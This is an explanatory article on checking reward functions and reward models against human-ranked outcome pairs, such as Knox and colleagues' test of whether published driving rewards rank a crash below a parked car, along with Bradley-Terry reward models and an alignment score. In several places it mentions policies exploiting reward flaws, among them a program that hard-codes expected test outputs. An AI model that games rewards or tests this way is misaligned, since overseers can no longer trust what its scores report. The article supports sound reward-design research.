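# Testing reward functions and reward models against human-ranked pairs of outcomes

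## What it means to test a reward with ranked outcomes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its reward, a number that measures its success. Engineers use it to train controllers for cars and robots. Developers of language models use a variant, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train models to give answers that people like. In both cases, someone has to supply the rule that computes the reward, and that rule can be wrong. For example, a car may earn points for every metre it covers and lose too few for a collision. One way to catch such a mistake before training starts is to take two outcomes that people rank clearly, compute the reward of each, and check whether the outcome people prefer gets the higher reward.

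### From rewards to a ranking

A task unfolds in steps. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings (the position of a car, say, or the board in a game of chess), takes an action and receives a reward. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy. One complete run, with all its states and actions from start to finish, is a trajectory. The reward function assigns the number at each step, and adding up the numbers along a trajectory gives its return:

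$$G(\tau) = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is the plain sum of the rewards. Training changes the policy to raise its average return.

A reward function assigns every trajectory a number, so it ranks all trajectories from best to worst, even if its designer never considered that order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) extends the ranking to gambles by comparing expected returns. In its example, a car can drive safely (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes the tenth time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, use the same numbers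 and mark the result as a mismatch with the human ordering. The reward function orders the three certain outcomes correctly but ranks the gamble too high. Changing the crash return to −100 lowers the gamble's expected return to −1, which puts it below staying parked, while the order of the three certain outcomes stays the same.

These comparisons assume that both trajectories start from the same point. Engineers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning. One standard kind, potential-based shaping, shifts each trajectory's return by an amount that depends only on where the trajectory began, so it preserves the order of two trajectories with the same start but may reverse the order of two with different starts.

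### The pair test

People find it hard to score trajectories consistently, but sometimes find it easy to say which of two is better. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses such judgments to check a reward function. If people prefer trajectory A to trajectory B, the function must give A a higher return than B.

An example from Knox shows how a sensible-looking reward can fail. An agent on a grid has to reach a goal as fast as possible. One candidate reward subtracts 1 point per step, so the return equals minus the travel time. Another gives 1 point for each step towards the goal and nothing otherwise. Suppose the goal is four cells away. In trajectory A, the agent walks straight there. In trajectory B, it steps forward and back three times and then walks there, taking ten steps in all. Anyone would rank A first. The per-step penalty gives A −4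 and B −10, which matches that ranking. The bonus gives A 4 and B 7, because B contains seven steps towards the goal. We can therefore see that the bonus ranks the pair wrongly without training an agent.

If the human ranking is right, one such failure refutes the claim that the reward orders outcomes as people do. Knox and colleagues add that a mismatch does not by itself measure how bad the flaw is, though a mismatch on a pair about which people feel strongly suggests a serious one. Their own pair compares a drive that ends in a crash with a car that stays parked. A pass shows only that the reward ranks that one pair correctly. For example, the faulty bonus passes easily if B is an agent that never moves, because A scores 4 points and B scores 0.

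The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about programs, saying that tests can reveal bugs but cannot show that none remain. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes, however, that if the possible inputs are finite, testing all of them amounts to a proof. That might be possible for a reward in a toy task with a handful of outcomes, but not for one in driving.

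Sometimes a reward fails to match a ranking because of the ranking itself or the kind of reward used. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no three numbers can reproduce those preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions preferences must meet for a reward to express them. The person must have a judgement on every pair, even if only indifference, and the preferences must not form a cycle. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options must not change which one the person prefers. For any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two must be exactly as good as the middle outcome. A fifth condition concerns how preferences change when the same step comes before two different histories, and it allows the reward to depend on the latest step alone.

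That last condition is easy to break. Suppose a cleaning robot starts and ends each job at its dock, and its sensors don't register mud. Cleaning the kitchen and then the garden consists of the same steps as cleaning them in the opposite order. Without discounting, any reward computed from single steps gives the two runs equal returns, though the owner clearly prefers the kitchen first, because the robot would otherwise track mud into it. The reward function needs more information here, since no change of weights will help.

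### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Nobody can write a rule that scores answers to arbitrary questions, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from data. The starting point is a prompt, the outcome is a complete answer, and a reward model gives the whole answer one score, which is also its return. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label showing which answer a rater chose.

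The standard way to turn such pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, each item has a hidden strength $p$, and a judge picks item $i$ over item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, turns this into

$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

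Suppose one answer scores 3 and the other 2. The gap is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 102 also give about 73%.

To fit the model, developers take a language model, add a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, and train both to minimise the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, and training corrects the scores nearly three times as strongly in the second case. Pairs that are in the wrong order or nearly tied therefore have the most influence on training.

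The formula is a contestable assumption about people. It requires the percentages on different pairs to fit together. If raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, each preference implies a score gap of 1, so the gap between A and C is 2 and raters must choose A over C 88% of the time. If they do so only 73% of the time, no scores fit exactly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), which models raters whose attention varies between comparisons, shows that exact scores exist only if the gaps implied by the raters' choices sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Practitioners fit the model whether or not this condition holds, and when it doesn't, the fitted scores can reverse the ranking that raters would reach by deliberation.

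Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, leave noise out of the preference model when a language model does the labelling. They assume that the language model always prefers the outcome with the higher return, and look for weights that satisfy one inequality per pair.

A reward model passes the pair test if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, whether by 0.01 or by 5, so the exact probabilities hardly matter. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that reward models should aim to order answers correctly and don't need calibrated probabilities.

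Training fits a reward model to the order of its training pairs, so testing it on those pairs mostly measures how well it learned them. The test needs pairs from outside the training data, and keeping them outside takes care. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* recounts how Lambert showed that a preference dataset released in September 2024 by Skywork, a developer of reward models, accidentally overlapped with RewardBench, a public benchmark of answer pairs. Skywork's work had already topped the benchmark. A second version of the dataset left out samples that shared long runs of words with the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (2025) was designed to use new prompts from people, whereas most earlier benchmarks had reused prompts from well-known evaluations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues separated training and test data further by training on imagined trajectories and keeping 500 real ones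 solely for evaluation.

Hand-written rewards need the same caution. A designer who adjusts the weights until the reward ranks ten chosen pairs correctly has fitted it to those pairs, and needs at least one new pair to test it.

### How far the comparison with unit tests goes

The procedure resembles a unit test, a small automatic check on one piece of code. *Perfect is the enemy of test oracle* (2023) lists the parts of such a test: an input, a call to the code, the output, and an oracle, which is the means of determining whether the output is right. A test of a sorting routine supplies a few items, runs the routine and compares the result with the correct list. In a reward test, the input is a pair of outcomes, the call computes their two returns, and the oracle is the human ranking.

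That oracle is much weaker than a correct list. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) observes that developers of ordinary software usually fix the expected output beforehand. Learned systems often have no such value to compare against, and nobody knows what number a good answer should receive. Ranking avoids the problem because it requires only a relation between two outputs, much as a tester who does not know the sine of $x$ can still check that it equals the sine of $\pi - x$. Unlike the sine identity, however, a preference is a judgement, so the rater may be mistaken and another rater may disagree.

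Many different reward functions can also pass a test that checks only the order of outcomes. In the driving example, crash penalties of −50 and −100 both pass the same three comparisons, but for a car that crashes one time in ten, the first favors driving and the second favors staying parked.

The most serious difference from testing an ordinary program is how a reward function is used after the test. Users give an ordinary program inputs for their own reasons, so a rare bug mostly stays rare. With a reward function, an optimiser shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, including outcomes that score highly by mistake, so training in effect searches through inputs that nobody tested. Even best-of-N sampling, which draws several answers from a fixed model and keeps the top-scoring one, does this to some extent. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier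 studies that high accuracy on pairs resembling the training data does not guarantee good results downstream.

The phrase "unit-test reward" also has another meaning. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it refers to a reward for writing code. The system runs a candidate program against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise, so the unit tests are the reward function. A pair test would check whether that function ranks programs as people do, for instance by comparing a sound program with one that hard-codes the expected outputs.

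### Testing the reward and testing the policy

Most practitioners judge a reward by training on it and looking at the result. Knox reports a survey of 24 expert practitioners in which 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. This takes a lot of time and compute, and Muslimani and colleagues note that it can tailor the reward to one particular algorithm or environment. The result also depends on the training as well as the reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, observe that a good reward can look bad if training is unstable, and that a policy that exploits a flaw can make a bad reward seem to work.

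Examining the trained policy can reveal that a reward is hard to learn from, which checking it against ranked pairs does not. A reward of 1 for arriving and 0 otherwise may rank outcomes sensibly and still be nearly useless, because current algorithms struggle to learn from such infrequent signals.

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) combines the two kinds of test in a racing video game. A language model proposes a batch of reward functions, and the system scores each one against stored preferences. It trains agents only with the highest-scoring functions. A model that can process video then compares the agents, and the system adds these comparisons to the stored preferences for the next round.

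Test-driven reinforcement learning sounds like the pair test, but it tests the trajectories that a policy produces during training rather than a reward. In *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2025), a pass-fail test returns 1 or 0, and an indicative test returns a measurement. For a simulated walker that has to run, the designer wants a torso close to upright, a torso height above 1.2 and a speed of 8. The goal is a policy whose trajectories pass every pass-fail test.

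The method builds its reward from those tests. Two trajectories tie if both pass every test; otherwise, the one that passes more ranks higher. If they pass the same number, the method ranks them by success on the tests that past trajectories have failed most often, and then by the measurements. It fits a return function to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, breaks the return into per-step rewards and trains the policy on them. On a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the method matched or beat the handcrafted rewards, though it improved more slowly at first. In the running task, the policy trained on the handcrafted reward stayed upright but ran too low, while the test-driven policy met all three requirements, though less steadily.

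A pair test could have pointed to that weakness without a training run. The handcrafted reward per step is (3 × stand + upright)/4 × (5 × move + 1)/6, where each component has a maximum of 1. A low, fast runner with 0.8 for stand and 1 for the other components gets 0.85. A runner at full height with 0.8 for move and 1 for the others gets 0.83. A designer who cares more about height than about the last bit of speed would rank them the other way round. This ranking tests the reward itself, whereas in the method of Yu and colleagues the designer uses tests to judge behaviour, and the reward is a by-product that still needs its own check.

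The definition does not settle which pairs to rank, whose ranking counts when people disagree or a language model does the labelling, or how to score the result. The 500 evaluation trajectories of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make 124,750 possible pairs, far more than a person could rank with care, so a tester has to choose among them. Scoring is also a choice, because 90% may not be a fair score for a reward that gets 90 of 100 pairs right if one of the misses is a fatal crash. The definition also leaves open how much can be learned about the trained policy from a pass on any number of pairs.

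## Hand-picked pairs for hand-written reward functions

Knox and colleagues tested reward functions from published research on self-driving cars by comparing a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with leaving the car parked. They reviewed 19 papers that apply reinforcement learning to driving, 13 from leading robotics and machine learning venues and six from venues that focus more on driving, and studied ten closely. They could calculate the return of both outcomes for nine of the ten, and seven of those nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

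Knox and colleagues excluded the tenth paper because collisions seemed impossible in its task. They did no calculations for the nine papers outside the close study, but after examining those papers' rewards, they expected a similar share to fail.

### Choosing the pair and computing both returns

Knox and colleagues assumed that any appropriate group of stakeholders would prefer a parked car to one that is certain to crash. They didn't poll anyone, and there was little need to for this pair. Comparing a slow, smooth drive with a fast, jerky one would have been a much weaker test, since a mismatch might only mean that the designer and the critic have different tastes.

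The pair is also simple enough to score by hand. Take the reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a driving simulator. It gives 1 point per metre of progress along the route and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, 2 points if the car ends up entirely on the pavement and 2 points if it ends up entirely in the other lane. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h, swerves into the other lane halfway and wrecks itself gets

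$$500 + 3 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501.$$

A parked car scores 0. The swerve and the crash together subtract about 2 points, as much as the car gains by driving two metres.

The same calculation for all nine rewards gives the following returns. Each reward has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, original reward | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
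| CARLA, policy first trained on human driving | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, reward based on a precomputed path | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| CARLA, high-level decisions with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Highway with overtaking | about 670 | 0 | about 1,360 |
| Racing video game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
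| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

Only the last two rewards rank the crash below the parked car. (Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the crash in the crowd, but their formula gives about −2,342, and their later results rest on that value.)

These calculations need details that papers often leave out. In the intersection task, the car loses 0.01 points per 0.2-second step and a run ends after 20 seconds, so a car that never moves loses 1 point. If runs lasted longer than 202 seconds, that car would lose more points than one that crashed halfway, and the same reward formula would fail the test. Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and the conditions that end a run. Knox and colleagues got the missing details for the others by writing to their authors.

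Where a detail was still missing, they made assumptions, such as a 1 km route and driving that incurs no avoidable penalties. Assuming good driving also raises the return of the crash trajectory, half of which is good driving, but most of the margins in the table are far too wide for this to matter. The calculations also leave out discounting, but including it would not have changed the result for any of the seven, because it shrinks a penalty at the end of a drive more than the rewards before it.

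### Reward shaping and the wrong order

Most of the failing rewards give the car points at every step but subtract points only once for a crash. In the roundabout task, a car driving at 5 metres per second earns about 5 points every tenth of a second and loses 10 for a collision, so a crash cancels only the points from a fifth of a second of driving. The racing reward has no crash penalty, although Knox and colleagues point out that nobody should judge a racing game by the standards of real roads.

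Designers often add such rewards as hints to speed up learning, which is called reward shaping. The standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning advise against it, and Knox and colleagues summarise their advice as "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." They were confident that 13 of the 19 papers went against this advice. The shaping rewards cars for overtaking, keeping to the centre of the lane or staying away from other vehicles, and penalises them for changing lanes or steering at all. These behaviours are reasonable in most traffic, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

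All seven rewards that ranked the crash above the parked car contain shaping terms, and the two that ranked the pair correctly contain none. Nine rewards are too few to prove that shaping caused the errors, and a large enough crash penalty could have outweighed the shaping terms. But the motion-planner reward shows how shaping can outweigh a penalty. It gives 7.5 points a second for keeping a distance from other vehicles. In the 30 seconds before the crash, the car gains 225 points for this, then loses 50 for the collision. The parked car gets the same bonus but loses about 17 points a second for missing its desired speed, and it loses another 50 when it runs out of time, the same penalty as for a crash.

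Some kinds of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. None of the eight closely studied papers with shaped rewards discussed such a guarantee, and none separated the hints from the reward that defines the goal. Only two acknowledged the shaping, and only one of these, on the racing game, discussed its drawbacks. Its cars did not take the best line through the course, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track. Knox recommends writing a reward without hints first, then adding any shaping as a separate function. A designer can then run the pair test on the reward meant to express the goal, and plot the returns from both functions during training to see whether the policy is getting more reward from the hints while doing worse on the goal.

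### Testing the reward with a gamble

A reward can pass the crash pair with a wide range of crash penalties, as a toy example shows. Suppose a car on a 10 km trip earns 1 point per kilometre, loses $c$ points if it crashes halfway, and gets 0 if it stays parked. Arrival earns 10 points and a crash earns $5 - c$. With $c = 3$, the crash earns 2 points and outranks parking, so the reward fails. With $c = 50$, the crash earns −45 and the reward passes, as it would with any $c$ above 5.

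But drivers don't choose between parking and a certain crash. They choose between parking and a trip that will probably go well, and they sometimes refuse to drive, for example in severe weather. To test how a reward handles that choice, Knox and colleagues use three outcomes and a gamble. Call the chance of arriving $p$ and the chance of crashing $1 - p$. At some value of $p$, the gamble has the same expected return as staying parked:

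$$p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}) = G(\text{park}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the indifference point,

$$p = \frac{G(\text{park}) - G(\text{crash})}{G(\text{arrive}) - G(\text{crash})}.$$

For the toy reward with $c = 50$, this is (0 + 45)/(10 + 45) = 9/11, or about 82%, which means 4.5 successful trips per crash. Those trips cover 45 km, and the trip that ends in the crash adds 5 km, so the reward gives the same expected return to parking and to driving with one crash every 50 km. A car that crashed every 60 km would score better by driving than by staying parked.

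The answer equals $c$ because, over many trips, the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses $c$ points per crash, so it breaks even at one crash every $c$ kilometres, whatever the length of each trip. Trip length does affect the simple pair test. On a 200 km trip, the reward with $c = 50$ gives a crash halfway 100 − 50 = 50 points and fails. The gamble therefore reveals a weakness on a short trip that the simple pair reveals only on a long one.

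Knox and colleagues applied this test to the two published rewards that had passed. The intersection reward has an indifference point of 83%, or about five successful crossings per crash. Because the crossings are so short, this means one crash every 0.11 km. The crowd reward's indifference point is 96%, or one crash every 1.02 km.

For comparison, they estimated how far different groups of American drivers travel per police-reported crash. The law allows sober 16- and 17-year-olds to drive but forbids drunk driving, so the risk American society accepts should lie very roughly between that of a sober and a drunk driver of that age. They estimated the drunk teenager's crash rate by multiplying the sober rate by 37, a figure from research on blood alcohol. Even under the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, driving would score higher than parking for a policy that crashes about 2,000 times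 as often as the drunk teenager.

In the toy reward, $c$ would have to be about 2,000 to match the drunk teenager and 37 times that to match the sober one. The comparison is crude because it sets police-reported crashes on real roads against any collision on a simulated map 40 metres wide. Even so, better data would have to change the estimate by a very large amount to bring the reward within the range of human drivers.

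The same test works in other tasks if the middle outcome is one the agent can guarantee, usually by doing nothing or taking a default action. The other two outcomes are then winning and losing a gamble. For instance, a video game player who could finish a level immediately may instead go after extra points and risk running out of time.

Some mismatches call for a different kind of reward. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. A reward of 1 point per kilometre gives both cars an average of 5 points on a 10 km trip, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that sometimes cancels than the one that always leaves them halfway. Neither car crashes, so no crash penalty can separate them, and the designer has to change how the reward measures progress.

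Knox and colleagues also discuss how a designer might choose the weights without guessing. One option is to express every term in money. Some prices already exist. For example, the US Department of Transportation uses the value of a statistical life to price small reductions in the risk of death, and in 2020 it put that value at $11.6 million.

### The worry that a cautious car will never move

A penalty large enough to require human-level safety may make training fail. If $c$ is 2,000, a beginner that crashes every kilometre loses 1,999 points per kilometre, and it loses nothing if it stands still. Standing still is the right choice for such a bad driver, so the reward ranks the two correctly. But a policy that settles on standing still gathers no experience and never improves. On this view, lenient penalties are necessary in practice.

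Knox and colleagues reply that designers can address this problem in training without changing the goal. They can start from a policy that already drives fairly well. They can also begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the policy improves. The smaller penalties are then a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward function is the one that passed the test.

They also point out a problem with keeping a lenient penalty permanently. Whether a penalty encourages driving depends on how well the policy already drives. With $c = 50$, a policy that crashes every 60 km gets a higher reward by driving, while one that crashes every 40 km gets a higher reward by parking. A penalty chosen to keep an unskilled policy driving is therefore too weak for a better one, and a penalty that has to change with the policy's skill cannot represent what people want from the finished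 car.

I find no experiment behind this reply.

Knox and colleagues leave it to future work to show that cars can learn from strict rewards. Some training algorithms also clip rewards to a fixed range, which can erase the designer's weighting. In an example from Knox, a collision earns −1,000,000 and reaching the destination earns +1. Clipping to the range −1 to 1 would reduce the collision penalty to 1 point, the same size as the reward for arriving. The designer therefore has to test the reward as the algorithm will use it.

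### Why looking at trained behaviour is a different test

Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive, and adjusted the terms or weights until they were satisfied.

A policy's behaviour depends on its training as well as its reward, so this process can miss a dangerous reward if the policy is too weak to find the outcomes that the reward scores too highly. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train for longer with the reward they have chosen, which gives the policy more time to find those outcomes. The return of a given crash doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so a designer who computes it before training can assess the reward separately.

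Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), measured how strongly the assessment of a reward function depends on the training set-up. Their test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

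They trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by the true score the agents accumulated during training. Then they changed either the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12 or less in all four comparisons. Agents trained on one reward function averaged between 5,000 and 20,000 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with a discount factor of 0.8. When they switched between four learning algorithms, using a smaller set of 107 reward functions, the correlations were between −0.08 and 0.25.

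These scores cover the whole of training, so they depend on how fast the agent learns as well as how well it behaves at the end. A sound reward function can therefore score low because it is slow to learn from. The experiment also covers only one simple task, but it undermines the inference that a reward function must be good because one algorithm did well with it.

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that a reward they had discarded did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with one of these algorithms and submitted another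 that scored 1,031.

Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted rewards whose best policy was wrong when food and water were in opposite corners. Most participants had scored each state by how good it was, without adding the scores up over time. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look sensible.

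Comparing two outcomes would have shown this in a minute. Suppose the agent starts at the water, hungry but not thirsty, and the food is nine steps away. In one outcome, it walks to the food, eats for five steps, becomes thirsty and walks back, hungry again. That earns roughly 9 × 0.3 + 5 × 1 − 9 × 1 = −1.3 points. In the other, it drinks for all 23 steps and earns 23 × 0.3 = 6.9. The participant wanted an agent that eats, but the reward gives the higher score to the one that never does. Muslimani and colleagues later used the same task to study how 11 practitioners chose between rewards. The practitioners' rate of picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41% when they could see how well each reward agreed with human rankings.

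Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error for tuning a separate shaping function, which is part of the training method. They also accept it when watching a policy changes the designer's mind about what the task should be, as long as the designer changes the reward only to match that new understanding.

### Later uses of the check

Driving researchers have been slow to change their habits, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found too little emphasis on reward design in autonomous driving. Much of the later use of ranked outcomes comes from work on automating reward design, where candidate rewards are checked against the rankings to decide whether they are worth a training run.

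In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a language model write reward functions as code for simulated robot arms. After a first training run, the system has some trajectories that completed the task and some that failed. Nobody needs to label pairs of these trajectories, since a success should outrank a failure. When the language model revises its code, the system checks whether the new reward function ranks successes above failures. If too few pairs are in the right order, the system skips training and sends the language model the share that were correct, along with details of two trajectories. On 10 of 12 tasks, the resulting policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written rewards.

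Their check compares the average reward per step, but training maximises the sum. They chose the average because a run ends when the robot succeeds, so a failed run often lasts longer and collects more reward. But a reward function that gives failed runs a higher total may itself be flawed. If a success takes 20 steps at 1 point each and a failure lasts 100 steps at 0.5 points each, the success has the higher average, but it totals 20 points and the failure totals 50. A robot trained on this reward could score higher by hovering near the goal than by finishing. The check would pass this reward even though it contains the same mistake that Booth and colleagues found in human designers.

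Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use pairs to set the weights as well as to judge them, in tasks that include highway driving. They found that a language model asked to write a reward directly often produced a poor one, even when the prompt described the true reward in great detail. Their alternative presents pairs of imagined outcomes that differ in at most two features. It looks for pairs whose ranking still varies among the weights consistent with all the earlier answers, because asking about any other pair would teach the designer nothing.

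*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure with a guaranteed limit on the number of questions. In the toy driving reward, suppose the designer knows only that $c$ lies between 0 and 100,000. The designer can ask people whether they would rather leave the car parked or let it drive with one crash every 50,000 km. If they would let it drive, $c$ must be below 50,000, and if they would park it, $c$ must be above 50,000. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to about 100 points. With several weights, the range becomes a region with one dimension per weight. Each answer cuts away part of that region, and the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

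Each question splits the remaining weights, so no answer can contradict an earlier one. The designer therefore never has to reconcile conflicting answers, but one careless answer can permanently rule out the right weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the mistake.

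## Turning many comparisons into one score

Published driving rewards either pass or fail the crash test that Knox and colleagues applied to them. A failure is enough to reject a reward, but a pass/fail result gives little help to a designer who is still adjusting one. If a change reduces the number of misordered pairs from six out of twenty to two, the reward still fails, although the change clearly helped.

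Checking many pairs can also reveal a flaw that doesn't show in a trained policy's behavior. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that can reach three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and puts C above B. An agent trained on this reward correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. Comparing all three pairs would have shown the error in ranking B and C before any training.

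### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turn such a count into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The workshop abstract *Analyzing Reward Functions via Trajectory Alignment* proposed an earlier version and used it to measure how often human-designed rewards disagree with people's preferences.

A person first ranks some pairs of outcomes, and may call a pair a tie. The tester then computes the returns and counts four kinds of pair. $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ those that tie only for the person. The score is

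$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

This formula is called Kendall's tau-b. It gives 1 for complete agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. When there are no ties, it equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. A reward that orders three quarters of the pairs correctly therefore scores 0.5, and one that orders them at random scores about 0.

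In the earlier driving example, a safe drive returns 10, parking 0 and a crash −50, and a gamble with a 10% risk of crashing averages 4. A person would probably rank the safe drive first, then parking, then the gamble, then the crash. Four outcomes make six pairs. Five of them have the same order under the reward as in the person's ranking, and one is reversed because the gamble's average of 4 is higher than parking's 0. The score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

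A tie lowers the score less than a reversal does. If a crash returned −90, the gamble would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as parking. Five pairs would then agree and one would be tied under the reward, giving a score of 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91. If the person were also indifferent between parking and the gamble, the pair would drop out of the formula and the score would be 1.

Every pair has equal weight, however serious the mistake. The reward in the driving example makes only one error, so its score of 0.67 looks respectable, but that error favours sending out a car that crashes on one trip in ten. The score also depends on which outcomes the tester includes. If we add a worse crash with a return of −200, which everyone ranks last, we get four new easy pairs, and the score rises to (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 although the reward hasn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only between rewards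 tested on the same pairs.

The person doesn't have to rank every possible pair, but the method assumes their preferences contain no cycles. The score depends on both the reward function and its discount factor. For example, 10 points on the tenth step are worth 9.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 and 3.9 with a factor of 0.9, so they are worth more than 5 points on the first step only with the higher factor.

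### Changes that leave the score alone

Two reward functions can contain very different numbers and still encourage the same behaviour. A good score has to be the same for both, or designers will waste time on differences that don't matter. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping and positive rescaling don't change their score.

Potential-based shaping starts from a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives each state a number. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, it adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward. Over a run that never ends, what one step adds for reaching a state cancels what the next step subtracts for leaving it. Only the potential of the first state remains:

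$$G'(\tau) = G(\tau) - \Phi(s_0).$$

This is why shaping preserves the order of two outcomes with the same start. If the start is random, the order is guaranteed to be preserved if and only if both outcomes have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, some potential will reverse the pair. Suppose a trip from home returns 10 and a trip from the office returns 8. A potential of 5 at home and 0 at the office lowers the first return to 5 and leaves the second at 8, which reverses their order. To rule this out, Muslimani and colleagues fixed the starting position when they collected trajectories for their study.

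Rescaling the rewards leaves every pair in the same order, because multiplying every reward by a positive number $\alpha$ and adding a constant $\beta$ turns a return of $G$ into $\alpha G + \beta/(1-\gamma)$.

Both proofs assume infinite trajectories, but the trajectories that people rank are usually finite. Gleave and colleagues show that shaping a trajectory of $T$ steps leaves an extra term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, which depends on the final state. With a discount factor of 0.99, this term is about 13% of the final state's potential after 200 steps, which could be enough to reverse the ranking of a close pair.

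Adding a constant to each step's reward matters more when runs differ in length. Suppose one run earns 10 points in 5 steps and another earns 8 points in 20. Ignoring discounting, adding 1 point per step changes the totals to 15 and 28. The score changes, as it should, because the new reward encourages the agent to take more steps.

### Two small studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. They recruited 11 reinforcement learning practitioners and used Booth and colleagues' grid task with food and water. Participants saw two reward functions at a time and had to pick the one that better matched the preferences of a "domain expert", who had supposedly ranked 12 trajectories. Participants could watch videos of all 12.

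Each participant worked under three conditions. In one, they saw only the reward functions. In another, they also saw each function's coefficient, and in the third they saw the coefficient and a chart of where the reward's ranking differed from the expert's. Muslimani and colleagues trained agents on both rewards, using three algorithms and a range of settings, to find out which was better.

With the reward functions alone, participants picked the better one 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. They were right 93% of the time with the coefficient, and 95% with both the coefficient and the chart. Muslimani and colleagues report a 41% improvement, but this is relative, and the coefficient added 28 percentage points. Participants' workload ratings fell from 3.2 to 2.0 on a seven-point scale. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but this difference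 was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the timing excludes the work an expert would need to do to rank the trajectories.

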